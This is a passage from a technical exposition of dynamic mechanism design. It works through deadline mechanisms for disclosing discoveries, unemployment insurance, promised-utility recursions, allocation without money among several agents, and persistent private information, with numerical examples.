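Suppose the current period has a weight of 0.1 and everything after it 0.9. The principal promises the engineer 0.4 for disclosing now and 0.3 for disclosing next period, and gives him 0.2 in the meantime. Waiting is worth 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.29 to him, so he strictly prefers to disclose now. Cutting the 0.4 to 0.29 would lower her payoff after a disclosure from 1.6 to 1.16, so she should raise the 0.2 to 0.5 instead. Waiting is then worth 0.32, he still discloses at once, and she earns 0.3 more in any such period when he has found nothing.

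Such a change always exists. If the agent strictly prefers to disclose, then today's promise is above u₁, or today's payoff for silence is below u₁, or tomorrow's promise is below u₁. Otherwise, waiting would be worth at least as much as disclosing. The principal gains by moving whichever payoff it is slightly towards u₁, and the agent still has no reason to wait. The published proof needs more steps because, in continuous time, a change at a single instant doesn't affect anyone's payoff.

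The promise U(t) equals the value of staying silent from t onwards, so the principal's choice of what a silent agent gets also determines U(t) at every date.

### Paying early and stopping

Suppose that F₀ is a straight line up to u₀, as it is in the engineer's firm. If he never disclosed anything after date t, the principal would earn F₀(U(t)) from then on, because averaging points on a straight line gives another point on it. If the discovery comes at a random date τ, her payoff is therefore

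F₀(U(0)) + the average of exp(−rτ) [F₁(U(τ)) − F₀(U(τ))].

The first term is what she would earn if the discovery never came, and the second is what the discovery adds. It adds most when the promise is at u⋆, the point where the two frontiers are furthest apart. For the engineer, the gap is 3u up to 0.5 and 3 − 3u beyond it, so u⋆ is 0.5.

Suppose the principal takes any schedule of payments for silence that stays between u⋆ and u₀ and moves some of the payment earlier, keeping the total value at date 0 the same. The first term doesn't change. The agent has less left to collect at every later date, so U(t) falls towards u⋆ and the gap widens. The principal gains no matter when the discovery comes, so the change is an improvement whatever she believes about the date.

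She can keep doing this until the agent gets u₀, the most she would ever want to give him, up to some date D and u⋆ from then on. Curello and Sinander show (Theorem 1) that when the old frontier is straight, every undominated mechanism has this form, which they call a *deadline mechanism*.

Some deadlines are too early whatever the principal believes about the date of discovery. Suppose the new design also comes in a stripped-down version, worth 0.2 to the engineer and 1.9 to the principal. The full version is better for both of them, but the gap between the frontiers is now widest where the engineer gets 0.2, so u⋆ drops to 0.2. An engineer who discloses after the deadline gets the stripped-down version for ever. Both would gain by switching to the full version, but if engineers who discover late could count on the switch, those who discover earlier would have to be promised more to disclose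 promptly. With a deadline before about 0.47/r, even an engineer who disclosed at the start would be promised less than 0.5. The principal would want to give him more, so she should set a later deadline.

### The best deadline for the engineer

Go back to the single new design, and let the discovery arrive at a constant rate k, so the chance that it has come by date t is 1 − exp(−kt). With a deadline D, an engineer who discloses at t before D is promised 1 − 0.5 exp(−r(D−t)). After D he is promised 0.5. Seen from date 0, a discovery adds 1.5 exp(−rD) to the principal's payoff if it comes before D, and 1.5 exp(−rτ) if it comes later. Her average payoff is

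1 − 0.5 exp(−rD) + 1.5 exp(−rD)(1 − exp(−kD)) + 1.5 (k/(r+k)) exp(−(r+k)D),

which simplifies to

1 + exp(−rD) − 1.5 (r/(r+k)) exp(−(r+k)D).

Her payoff is highest when exp(−kD) = 2/3, which gives D = ln(1.5)/k, or about 0.41/k.

At that date, the probability that the engineer has already found the design is one third. Extending the deadline a little gives him slightly more whether or not he has found it. If he has, each extra unit he gets lowers the principal's payoff by 2, the rate at which F₁ falls beyond its peak. If he hasn't, each extra unit raises her payoff by 1, because the old product keeps running. The expected loss and gain are equal when he is twice as likely not to have found the design as to have found it. The discount rate doesn't affect this probability because the loss and the gain fall on the same date.

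Curello and Sinander show in Proposition 2 that, for smooth frontiers, the slope of F₁ at the promised payoff must average zero over the possible dates of discovery. This condition doesn't apply directly here because F₁ has a corner at 0.5, so we need the calculation above.

The table takes r = k = 1. If the principal could see the discovery herself, she would earn 1.5.

| What the engineer gets while he shows nothing | Principal's average payoff |
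|---|---|
| 1 for ever (no deadline) | 1.00 |
| 0.5 from the start (no grace period) | 1.25 |
| 1 until date 0.41, then 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 2/3 for ever | 1.17 |
| 1 until date 1.10, then 0 | 1.17 |

The last three schedules are all worth 2/3 to him at the start. Paying early helps the principal until the late payment reaches u⋆, but going further undoes the gain.

If the agent discloses a discovery before the deadline D, the principal can still keep her promises by running the old product until D and then switching to the new one. Both get exactly what they would get if she mixed the two products from the day he disclosed. This works because F₁ is linear between 0.5 and 1. If it were curved there, she would prefer to start using the discovery in part right away.

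After the deadline, an engineer who has reported no discovery gets 0.5 because the old product runs only half the time. This hurts both sides, and it hurts an engineer who has found nothing as much as one who is hiding a design.

The manager who hoards talent is treated more harshly at the deadline. Curello and Sinander suppose that he gets 1 while the worker is on his team and 0 otherwise, and that she produces nothing anywhere else until she has the new skill. Then u⋆ is 0, so head office takes her away at the deadline whether or not she is ready. If she produces 1 on the team and 2 in the new job, then by the same balancing argument the best deadline is when the chance that she is ready reaches one half. If she produced 10 in the new job, the chance would be one tenth. The deadline should therefore be earlier when head office has more to gain from her promotion.

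### When the old frontier bends

When F₀ is curved, the principal does better by using payoffs between u₀ and u⋆ than by jumping from one to the other. Theorem 2 covers this case when the discovery can't happen at date 0 and has no last possible date. The silent agent's payoff still starts at u₀ and moves toward u⋆, but it may do so gradually.

The speed comes from a balance at each date. If the principal raises x(t) slightly, she gains at the rate F₀′(x(t)) provided the discovery hasn't yet come. But she also raises every promise made for disclosure before t, because an agent who found something earlier could have waited to collect the extra. At the best schedule, the two effects cancel:

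(chance of no discovery by t) × F₀′(x(t)) + (sum of F₁′(U(s)) over dates s up to t, each weighted by the chance of discovery then) = 0.

The payoff falls faster when the discovery is more likely to arrive at that moment, given that it hasn't arrived yet, and more slowly when F₀ is more sharply curved.

Curello and Sinander solve this in closed form for quadratic frontiers. Take F₀(u) = u − u²/2, which peaks at 1, and F₁(u) = 1 + 2u − 2u², which peaks at 0.5. With r = k = 1, the best schedule is

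x(t) = 1/3 + (2/3) exp(−t), with promises U(t) = 1/3 + (1/3) exp(−t).

Agents who make the discovery before date 0.69 get more than the 0.5 the principal would like to give them, and those who make it later get less. Her average payoff is 0.972, compared with 1 if she saw the discovery herself. The best single drop from 1 to 1/3, at about date 0.81, gives her 0.959, so she loses little by using a simple deadline, even with this much curvature.

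### If the agent knows the date from the start

Gan and Li point out that their one-shot model covers a version of this problem in which the agent knows from the outset when the discovery will come. An earlier date means a larger choice set, because the principal can use the new technology for longer.

In the engineer's firm, a principal who also knew the date τ would run the old product until τ and the new design afterwards. Counted from date 0, the engineer would get

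u_c = 1 − 0.5 exp(−rτ).

That is close to 1 for an engineer whose discovery is far off and 0.5 for one who already has the design. The complete-information curve therefore falls all the way from the lowest type to the highest, so by the one-shot theorem every type should get the same promise.

The same trade-off as before determines the level of the promise. Raising it by one unit lowers the principal's payoff by 2 for each early discoverer, whose value on the curve is below the promise, and raises it by 1 for each late discoverer, whose value is above it. The best promise is therefore the curve's value at the date by which there is a one-third chance of discovery. With r = k = 1, this promise is 2/3, the amount the deadline of 0.41 gives every engineer, and the principal again earns 1.33.

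The two versions agree so closely because F₀ is straight. To bring a late discoverer down to 2/3, the principal has to give him less from the old product, and she doesn't care at which dates. One common path, with a deadline at 0.41, therefore suits every type. With a curved F₀ she would care about the dates, and if she learned the discovery date at the outset, she would hold his payoff constant at a level chosen for that date until the discovery, and at another constant level afterward. If nobody knows the date in advance, she has to put every agent who hasn't reported a discovery on the same declining path, which leaves her worse off.

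### Unemployment insurance

Curello and Sinander apply their results to a worker who gets a job offer at a random date. The state can see whether he is working but not whether he has an offer. He may delay starting the job to keep collecting benefits, and the studies they cite suggest that this is common.

The worker's payoff is his utility from consumption minus the disutility of his labour. The state cares about his payoff plus its net tax revenue, weighted by λ, the value it puts on public money. For example, suppose consuming C gives him utility 2√C, working L gives him disutility L²/2, and the wage and λ are both 1. If the state knew about offers, it would let everyone consume 1 and have the employed supply 1 unit of labour. The worker's payoff would then be 2 without a job and 1.5 with one, which is the conflict of interest the theory assumes.

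In this application u⋆ is always 0. An employed worker must consume more than an unemployed one to be equally well off, because work takes effort. The more people consume, the more it costs to raise their utility further. Curello and Sinander prove that the state therefore gains less from a worker having a job as his payoff rises. Under the best scheme, benefits start at the socially ideal level and fall towards the lowest standard of living that society accepts.

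Benefits should fall all at once only if F₀ is nearly straight. The worker's utility enters the state's objective linearly, so the curvature of F₀ comes from the cost of providing that utility. Cutting benefits at a deadline is therefore close to optimal if the utility of consumption has little curvature, or if tax revenue matters little compared with the worker's welfare. If neither is true, Curello and Sinander expect substantial gains from tapering benefits gradually.

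Some countries cut unemployment benefits at a deadline, and others cut them gradually. In the 2021 draft of the paper, Curello and Sinander describe the German system, which paid 60% of previous net salary up to a deadline and €446 a month after it. Italy cut its benefit by 3% a month from the fourth month. Under the theory, workers with worse job prospects should also have later deadlines. Germany and France give workers over about 50 more time, and both extended everyone's deadline by three months in the 2020 recession. These policies fit the theory, but a government might adopt them simply because voters feel sorry for older workers and for people who lose their jobs in a recession.

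The model assumes that all jobs are permanent and pay the same wage, that the worker can't save or borrow, and that offers never expire. If an offer could expire, he would already have a reason to start promptly. The scheme also needs more than a benefit schedule, because the state must promise more to a worker who starts early than to one who starts late. It delivers the difference through lower taxes or less work for the rest of his career. The state can't keep these promises if it taxes all employed people alike, however long they were out of work.

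### When he has to work for the discovery

Curello and Sinander's results still hold if the agent must exert hidden effort to make the discovery. The problem changes if he also learns from that effort whether the project is worth continuing. Li's *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) studies a firm that hires a scientist to develop a drug that may or may not be viable. Everyone can see a success, but before then the scientist may get a microscope reading that only he can interpret and that proves the drug is viable.

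A scientist with such a reading is more confident, so a smaller bonus for success is enough to keep him working. If the firm cut his bonus when he reported the reading, he would conceal it and keep working for the larger bonus. As with the deadline, the best contract leaves him indifferent between reporting at once and concealing.

Li shows that the firm can achieve this without asking for reports, by posting in advance a success bonus that depends only on the date. The bonus rises through a research stage and then drops to a constant low level. At that level, a scientist with no evidence gives up, while one with a good reading continues until he succeeds.

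The bonus has to rise partly because the prospect of a finding is a reward that shrinks over time. A scientist who gets his reading early can work through the remaining research periods for bonuses that more than cover his effort, but fewer of those periods remain as time passes. Li compares the result with grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Investigators submit a progress report every year, which the agency uses to decide whether to continue the project, but it generally sets each year's amount when it first makes the award.

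## Promises as the record of a repeated relationship

The engineer made one discovery, and Li's scientist had at most one reading to report. In many relationships, though, the agent learns something new every round. A patient on a hospital ward knows each evening how badly he needs the nurse, and a research group knows each week how much it needs a shared microscope. The principal has to ask, and her decision each round can depend on every answer so far. With two possible answers a round, there are more than a million possible histories after 20 rounds, and a full plan has to cover all of them.

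### Why one number is enough

Suppose the agent's type is drawn independently each round, and he always tells the truth under the mechanism. Suppose also that two histories leave him with the same *continuation utility*, his expected payoff from the next round on. If the principal expects to earn more after one history than after the other, she can follow the more profitable plan after both. The agent still tells the truth, because his earlier reports depended only on his payoff at the time and his continuation utility, which the switch leaves unchanged.

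This is the swap that justified the delivery step in the one-shot problem, applied to whole futures instead of single outcomes. It means the principal never gains by treating the two histories differently, so she only needs to remember the payoff she still owes the agent.

The swap requires each period's type to be drawn independently, so that a plan for the future is worth the same to the agent whatever his type is today and whether or not he has just lied about it. If types persist, the plan's value can depend on today's type, so one number is no longer enough to record it.

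Spear and Srivastava used the argument for a worker whose effort his employer can't see. They showed that four functions of the promise describe the best contract: his effort, his pay after each level of output, his next promise after each level of output, and the employer's profit. Higher output raises his pay and his next promise. For every promise, some level of output leaves it unchanged. The employer splits each reward between current pay and the next promise so that giving him a little more utility costs her the same either way.

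The principal only has to check that the agent never gains from a single lie followed by truthful reports, even though the agent could lie for many rounds. If that condition holds, the agent can drop the last lie from any strategy with a finite number of lies without losing anything, then the one before it, and so on. He can't gain from lying forever either, because discounting makes the gains from distant lies negligible.

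### A good the principal can't sell

In *Dynamic Allocation without Money*, Guo and Hörner (2020) study a principal who decides each round whether to supply a good that costs her something. The agent always enjoys the good, but only sometimes values it enough to justify the cost. One of their examples is a nurse and a patient who likes the nurse's company even when nothing is wrong. The principal can't charge for the good and never learns what it was worth to the agent. Her payoff is his value for the good minus the cost of supplying it.

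A two-round example shows how a promise helps. Suppose that in each round the good is worth 3 or 1 to the agent with equal probability and costs the principal 2.25, and that nobody discounts. If the two met only once, she would supply nothing, because the average value of 2 is below the cost. With two rounds, she could give the agent a quota of one unit. He would take it today if his value is 3 and save it otherwise, and she would earn 1/2 × 0.75 − 1/2 × 0.25 = 0.25. But a whole unit tomorrow is more than he needs to make him wait. If his value today is 1, a 50% chance of a unit tomorrow is worth as much to him as a unit now. If she promises that chance instead, he still waits and she earns 0.3125.

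With an endless horizon, let h and l be the high and low values, c the cost, q the chance of a high value and δ the discount factor, the weight on a payoff one round later. Payoffs are again scaled, here by 1 − δ, so that 1 in every round is worth 1. At the start of a round, before the agent learns his value, the principal owes him U. She chooses the chance of supplying the good after each report, p_h and p_l, and his next promise after each report, U_h and U_l. If W(U) is the most she can earn while keeping a promise of U, then

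W(U) = the maximum of (1 − δ)[q p_h (h − c) + (1 − q) p_l (l − c)] + δ[q W(U_h) + (1 − q) W(U_l)],

subject to three constraints. The first is *promise keeping*, which requires today's good and tomorrow's promises to add up to what she owes:

U = (1 − δ)[q p_h h + (1 − q) p_l l] + δ[q U_h + (1 − q) U_l].

The other two make the agent report a high value and a low value truthfully:

(1 − δ) p_h h + δU_h ≥ (1 − δ) p_l h + δU_l,

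(1 − δ) p_l l + δU_l ≥ (1 − δ) p_h l + δU_h.

W is a delivery value again, but the principal now delivers part of each promise by making another promise.

### Solving it by hand

Guo and Hörner plot W for δ = 0.95, l = 0.4, h = 0.6, c = 0.5 and q = 0.6. The good is worth 0.52 on average, so the principal can promise anything from 0 (never supplying it) to 0.52 (always supplying it).

Their solution rests on two observations. First, the principal should supply the good after a high report and withhold it after a low one for as long as she can, because she must keep her promises eventually and the good benefits both sides most when its value is high. Second, she should make a low-value agent indifferent between telling the truth and lying. With lotteries, W is concave, like the one-shot delivery value, so she loses by spreading tomorrow's promises further apart than truth-telling requires.

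These two observations determine tomorrow's promises. Because a low-value agent is willing to report a high value, the agent could do so in every round and still get exactly U. Today he would then receive the good for certain, so U = 0.05 × 0.52 + 0.95U_h, which gives

U_h = (U − 0.026)/0.95.

After a low report he gets 0.95U_l. Telling the truth is worth 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 more than that to a high-value agent, and his value is high 60% of the time. So U = 0.95U_l + 0.006, and

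U_l = (U − 0.006)/0.95.

If the principal owes him 0.36, a high report therefore lowers the promise to about 0.3516 and a low report raises it to about 0.3726. We can check both truth-telling constraints directly:

| Value today | If he tells the truth | If he lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.3516 = 0.364 | 0.95 × 0.3726 = 0.354 |
| 0.4 | 0.95 × 0.3726 = 0.354 | 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.3516 = 0.354 |

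His average over the two values is 0.6 × 0.364 + 0.4 × 0.354 = 0.36, so she also keeps her promise.

Guo and Hörner point out that with independent values the mechanism works like a two-part tariff. The promise is the balance of an account. Each round the mechanism deducts a fixed charge of 0.006, plus 0.02 if the agent takes the good, and multiplies the remainder by 1/0.95. The 0.02 charge equals what a unit is worth to the agent when his value is low.

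At a balance of 0.12, the interest just covers the standing charge. Below that, the balance shrinks even if the agent takes nothing. At 0.52, the interest covers a unit in every round, and the balance never falls. Between the two, whether the balance rises or falls depends on his luck.

### Where the promise ends up

The long-run outcome follows from how W changes with the promise. Suppose the principal wants to raise U by a tiny amount. She can leave today's decision alone and raise both of tomorrow's promises by that amount divided by δ. Raising both equally leaves the agent's reasons for telling the truth unchanged. Tomorrow's gain or loss reaches her discounted by δ, which cancels the division. She could equally well lower U in this way, and since W is already the best she can do, its slope must satisfy

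W′(U) = q W′(U_h) + (1 − q) W′(U_l).

So the slope today is the average of the slopes she may face tomorrow. A quantity with this property is called a *martingale*. The slope is also bounded. Near a promise of 0, she delivers utility by supplying the good when its value is high, and gains (h − c)/h = 1/6 per unit of utility. Near 0.52, she delivers extra utility by supplying the good when its value is low, and loses (c − l)/l = 1/4 per unit.

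A bounded martingale must converge. It can't converge while the promise is between 0.12 and 0.52, because each report then moves the promise to a point where the slope is different. Below 0.12 the slope is constant, but the promise falls whatever the agent reports. The promise therefore ends at 0, where the agent never gets the good again, or at 0.52, where the agent gets it forever.

The principal chooses the opening promise where W is highest, so its slope there is zero. The average of the final slopes must also be zero:

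(chance of ending at 0) × 1/6 − (chance of ending at 0.52) × 1/4 = 0.

The agent ends up with nothing with probability 0.6 and with the good for ever with probability 0.4. The 0.6 matches the 60% chance of a high value only by coincidence. Guo and Hörner stress that these probabilities depend only on the two values and the cost, not on patience or how often the value is high. If the cost were 0.55 instead of 0.5, the probability of ending up with nothing would rise to about 0.82.

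The account also gives the size of the opening promise. If the agent went on forever taking the good whenever its value was high, his charges, discounted to the start, would add up to a total that averages 0.36, with a standard deviation of about 0.031. He ends up with the good forever if this total is less than his opening balance, and with nothing if it is more. The best opening promise exceeds the total with probability 0.4, which makes it about 0.352. The principal then earns about 0.055, compared with 0.06 if she could see the agent's values and 0.02 if she supplied the good every round.

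The principal loses little on average, but all of the loss comes late, because at first she supplies the good exactly when she should. Any gap between the balance and the charges still to come doubles about every 14 rounds, so a modest run of high or low values can determine whether the agent ends up always or never getting the good. Guo and Hörner contrast this with models where the principal sells the good for profit, in which the inefficiency comes early and fades. In their own model, money would solve the problem at once, because the principal could charge 0.5 and let the agent decide.

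Paying the agent to go without the good would be less useful. Guo and Hörner show that if the principal can pay him but not charge him, and counts the payments as a cost, she never pays him when c − l is less than l. Here she loses only 0.1 by supplying a low-value unit, but he would want 0.4 to give it up.

The ending is hard to believe in some of their applications. No ward would ignore a patient forever because he had rung too often in his first month. Once the promise reaches 0, both sides would be better off making a new agreement. Guo and Hörner acknowledge this and suggest that if the parties can renegotiate, the promise would rise again from some lower limit. It could then stay permanently only at the upper end of its range.

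### Insurance, where the promise falls without bound

Thomas and Worrall reached a bleaker result for a person who dislikes risk and whose income nobody else can see. Myerson works through a simple version in which income is 2 or 0 with equal probability. With the preferences Myerson assumes, the person would accept a guaranteed income of about 0.76 instead. A lender who could see his income would even it out to 1 every period. If she offered the same arrangement without seeing his income, he would always claim to have earned 0. She can therefore lend him more when he reports a bad period only if he gives up enough future wealth to make a false claim unattractive.

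The martingale is now the marginal cost of a promise, the extra wealth needed to raise the person's lifetime utility by one unit. Raising all of tomorrow's promises equally again leaves his reasons for telling the truth unchanged, so today's marginal cost equals the average of tomorrow's. The cost must converge because it is a martingale that can't fall below zero. It can't converge to a positive number, because at any finite level of wealth he still needs insurance, and every bad period then moves him to a lower level. It therefore converges to zero. Extra utility costs almost nothing only when he is extremely poor, so with probability 1 his wealth and promised utility fall without limit.

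When the principal supplied a good, the relationship could end in two ways because the slope of W was bounded at both ends and the promise could reach either one. In the insurance problem, the cost of utility has no upper limit, and a martingale that can't go below zero has probability zero of diverging to infinity.

Bloedel, Krishna and Leukhina explain that in the classic version of this result, applied to a whole society, almost everyone eventually becomes destitute while a shrinking fraction of people consumes everything, even if the planner cares about everyone equally. This poverty results from the best insurance people can get, because they commit to it at the start, when the distant future counts for little.

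Myerson finds that the result reverses if the borrower can always turn to competing lenders. The borrower then saves more in good periods, and his wealth grows without limit with probability 1. He would still prefer the single lender at the outset, because she insures him better against the risks he faces now. Myerson therefore argues that a society that wants prosperous citizens may have to stop people from signing away their right to borrow elsewhere.

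### Computing the answer

Few problems can be solved by hand, but a computer can solve the recursion directly. It first finds which promises can be kept, starting with a range that is certainly too wide, such as 0 to 1. If tomorrow's promises were in that range, the most the principal could deliver would be 0.05 × 0.52 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.976. Repeating the calculation with 0.976 as the upper limit gives 0.953, and after about 120 steps the limit is within 0.001 of the correct value, 0.52.

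The second task is to find W. We start with a grid of promises over the range and a first guess for W, such as the payoff the principal would get if she could see the agent's values, which is U/6 for promises U up to 0.36 and then falls by 0.25 for each further unit. We put this guess on the right-hand side of the recursion, solve for the best choices at each grid point, and use the result as the next guess. Each pass shrinks the largest error by at least 5%. The first guess is wrong by at most about 0.005, so about 170 passes bring the error below one millionth.

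Tomorrow's promises usually fall between grid points. The best remedy is to let the principal use a lottery over the two neighbouring points whose average equals the promise, which amounts to drawing a straight line between the values of W at those points. Because W is concave, the line lies slightly below the true curve, so the computed payoff is a little too low, but a real mechanism achieves it. In this example, the error is at most about 0.0013 if the grid points are 0.01 apart, and about a hundredth of that if they are 0.001 apart.

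Rounding to the nearest grid point is worse because it breaks the constraints. With points 0.01 apart, the two promises that follow 0.36 become 0.35 and 0.37. A low-value agent then gets 0.95 × 0.37 = 0.3515 from telling the truth and 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.35 = 0.3525 from lying, so he lies.

The formulas for U_h and U_l also fail for promises below 0.026 and above 0.50, so the program has to treat those separately. If the principal owes 0.02, the formula gives a promise of −0.006 after a high report, which she can't deliver. A program that replaced it with 0 and still supplied the good would give the agent about 0.024, more than she owes. The correct solution is to supply the good after a high report with probability 0.02/0.026, or about 77%, and promise nothing more. She could also avoid the lottery by making him wait, because a promise of 0.02 grows past 0.026 in six rounds if she supplies nothing.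 A promise of 0.51 requires her to supply the good half the time even after a low report, and then in every round after that.

Several errors show up in the finished curve. W should be 0 at a promise of 0 and 0.02 at 0.52, and should never rise above the payoff when values are visible. A dent in the curve means the program has left out lotteries somewhere. Simulating the mechanism catches other mistakes. The simulated agents' average discounted payoff should match the opening promise, and about 60% of them should end with nothing. With 10,000 agents, chance alone would rarely move that share by more than one percentage point.

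### Several agents who want the same good

Now suppose that several research groups want the microscope each week and that lending it costs nothing. With a single group, the planner would lend it every time. With several, she wants to lend it to the group that values it most, but every group will claim to be that one. She has a promise to keep to each group, so the record is a *vector*, a list with one number per group.

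Balseiro, Gurkan and Sun (2019), in *Multiagent Mechanism Design Without Money*, study this problem for agents whose values are independent across agents and across rounds. With several agents, the range of possible promises from 0 to 0.52 becomes a region whose shape the planner doesn't know in advance. What she can promise one agent depends on what she has promised the others and on whether she can get them all to report truthfully.

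Suppose two agents have values spread evenly from 0 to 1. The table shows the most the principal could promise the second agent for various promises to the first.

| Promise to the first agent | If she could see both values | If she never asks and allocates at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.485 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 |

The true limit lies between the two columns. Balseiro and colleagues call a region of promise vectors *self-generating* if the planner can keep each one today using only promises from the same region for tomorrow. They prove that she can deliver every vector in such a region. The full set of deliverable promises is self-generating, and a computer can approximate it by applying this test repeatedly, as in the case with one agent, but the computation grows quickly with the number of agents.

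Balseiro and colleagues avoid the computation. They take the region of promises achievable when values are visible, shrink it slightly, and construct a mechanism that keeps the promises inside the smaller region. Each round, the good goes to the agent with the highest weighted value, where a larger promise means a larger weight. An agent who reports a higher value lowers his own next promise and raises the other's. The planner adjusts both promises so that the new vector lies on a line parallel to the edge of the region, a little further in. If either promise falls below a small threshold, she stops asking for reports and allocates at random with fixed probabilities from then on.

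The loss again comes late. In one of their simulations, the good almost always went to the right agent for an average of 409 rounds before the random phase began. With more patient agents, the random phase began after 1,396 rounds.

With two agents, the share of the ideal total that their mechanism loses shrinks in proportion to 1 − δ as δ approaches 1, and they prove that no mechanism's loss can shrink faster. For n agents, they prove only that the loss is at most proportional to (1 − δ) to the power 1/(n + 4). They also adapt the quotas of Jackson and Sonnenschein, which limit how many times each agent can report each value, but the loss from these quotas shrinks no faster than the square root of 1 − δ.

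These rates differ a lot. If δ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the loss with two agents falls by a factor of about 100 under their mechanism, but by at most about 10 under the quotas. The guarantee for three agents improves by a factor of less than 2.

### How fast the loss can shrink

Blanchard and Jaillet (2024) close most of that gap in *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers*. They show that the loss can shrink as fast as the square root of 1 − δ for any number of agents and any bounded values. If values are spread smoothly over a range, as Balseiro and colleagues assume, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1 − δ for any number of agents.

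The two rates differ because of how much value the planner loses when she favours one agent over the other. When values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, she can shift 0.01 of promised utility from one agent to the other and lose only 0.00015 of value in total, because she does it in the rounds where their values are nearly equal. Suppose instead that the first agent's value is 1 or 3 and the second's is 2 or 4. To favour the second agent, she has to give him the good when it is worth 3 to the first and 2 to him, which loses 1 each time. Blanchard and Jaillet show that with a few separate values like these, the square-root rate is usually the best possible.

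Ties reduce the loss further. If each agent's value is either 0 or 1, the planner can favour either of them without losing efficiency whenever both values are 1. When every agent is sometimes tied for the highest value, the loss shrinks exponentially fast. Blanchard and Jaillet construct an intermediate case where the loss shrinks like (1 − δ)^(3/4).

With a fixed number of rounds T and no discounting, 1/T replaces 1 − δ and the results are nearly the same, except that the loss never shrinks faster than 1/T. The exponential gains from ties disappear because the planner has fewer rounds left in which to keep a promise as the end approaches. Earlier work with an artificial currency reached 1/T even for separate values, but only under rules that let agents gain slightly from lying. If agents must have no reason to lie, Blanchard and Jaillet find that the best rate for such values is generally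 the square root of 1/T.

All these mechanisms require the planner to know how each agent's values are distributed. Two papers relax this requirement. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) gives the planner a costly way to audit reports, so she can learn the distributions while allocating. *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (2025) has the agents report their own distributions at the start. An agent who is always truthful is then guaranteed a certain payoff even if all the others conspire against him, with a shortfall over T rounds that grows more slowly than T.

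Other researchers do not try to maximise total utility, because without money there is no obvious way to compare different agents' utilities. *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025) describes an auction with artificial credits in which every agent has a fair share, for example a quarter of all rounds. Each agent's benchmark is the payoff he would get by having the good in the quarter of rounds when he values it most. He can secure half of that payoff on average, whatever the others do, by bidding a fixed amount in exactly those rounds.

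## When today's type predicts tomorrow's

Keeping one promise per agent works only if his value in one round doesn't help predict his value in the next. Often it does. A patient who badly needs the nurse tonight will probably need her tomorrow, and people with low incomes this year are more likely than others to have low incomes next year. Economists call this kind of private information *persistent*.

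### The same promise, worth more to a liar

Suppose a good is worth 3 or 1 to the agent in each round, and his value stays the same from one round to the next with probability 0.8. Nobody discounts the future. He has just reported a value of 1, and the principal owes him 1.4 from later rounds.

She could supply the good for certain in the next round, when he expects it to be worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Or she could wait one round longer. His value two rounds from now has a 68% chance of being the same as today's, so he expects the good to be worth 0.68 × 1 + 0.32 × 3 = 1.64 then, and an 85% chance of getting it is also worth 1.4 to him.

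But if he lied and his value today is really 3, the first plan is worth 2.6 to him and the second about 2.01. If values were independent across periods, the principal could swap any plan for another that kept the same promise. Here the swap changes what a liar gets, so an agent who tells the truth under one plan may lie under the other. If she has recorded only 1.4, she can't tell which plans will keep him truthful.

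Phelan and Fernandes (1999), in *A Recursive Formulation for Repeated Agency with History Dependence*, describe the difficulty as a loss of common knowledge. Both sides know how the agent ranks possible futures when shocks are independent, but when shocks are linked over time, his ranking depends on his private information.

### A promise for each value

Their remedy is to also record what a liar would get. Promise keeping requires the principal to deliver what she owes an honest agent. A second constraint, *threat keeping*, requires her plan to also give a past liar exactly the amount she had planned for him.

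Later work often stores the same information as one promise for each type the agent may have next round. In the example, let a be the promise if his next value is 3, and b the promise if it is 1. An agent whose value is 3 today expects 0.8a + 0.2b, and one whose value is 1 expects 0.2a + 0.8b. Supplying the good next round gives a = 3 and b = 1, while the delayed plan gives a ≈ 2.22 and b ≈ 1.20. Each pair determines both what an honest agent gets and what a liar gets. If the value were equally likely to stay or change, both types would expect the same amount, and one number would again be enough.

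The pair is enough because only the agent's next value matters for predicting the values after it. Once that value arrives, an agent who lied earlier and one who didn't are in the same position, and telling the truth is best for both. So the principal still has to deter only one lie at a time. She must also remember his last report, because it affects how likely she thinks each next value is.

Bloedel, Krishna and Leukhina (2025), in *Insurance and Inequality with Persistent Private Information*, use such a list of promises for any finite number of types and split the agent's information rent into two parts. The familiar part arises because he values today's outcome more than the type he is imitating does. The other arises because he also expects more from the future plan than that type does. In the example, this second part is 2.6 − 1.4 = 1.2 under the first plan and about 0.61 under the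 second.

Limiting what a liar would get can be wasteful once the agent has reported honestly. Phelan notes in *Recursive Optimal Mechanisms with History-Dependent, Privately-Observed Shocks* that the best mechanisms are in general inefficient after the fact, so both sides might then prefer to abandon the plan.

The same method helps when the type never changes but the contract runs for a long time. In *Principal-agent problems with adverse selection* (2026), a principal offers two contracts to two types. She can choose the utility each type gets from his own contract and the utility he would get from the other, which is four numbers in total, instead of searching over all pairs of contracts. The hard part is finding which pairs of utilities a single contract can give the two types.

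### Two rounds with persistence

Guo and Hörner show how much the principal loses from persistence in the earlier two-round problem. Today the good is worth 3 or 1 to the agent with equal probability, and it costs the principal 2.25. In this version, the agent's value stays the same tomorrow with probability k, which ranges from 1/2 (independent values) to 1.

Under a quota of one unit, the unit that a low-value agent saves for tomorrow is now worth 3 − 2k on average, so the principal earns

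½ × (3 − 2.25) − ½ × (2.25 − (3 − 2k)) = 3/4 − k.

Under the best rule, an agent who passes up today's unit gets tomorrow's with probability 1/(3 − 2k), which makes him indifferent between taking today's unit and passing it up when his value is 1. That shrinks the second term, and the principal earns (6 − 7k)/(12 − 8k).

| Chance that the value stays the same | Chance of a unit tomorrow after passing | Principal's payoff, best rule | Principal's payoff, quota of one |
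|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.313 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.172 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.071 | −0.05 |
| 6/7 | 0.78 | 0 | −0.107 |

Persistence hurts the principal in two ways. An agent with a low value today expects less from tomorrow's unit, so the principal has to promise that unit more often, and she loses more each time she supplies it. The quota stops being worthwhile at k = 3/4 and the best rule at k = 6/7, beyond which she supplies nothing.

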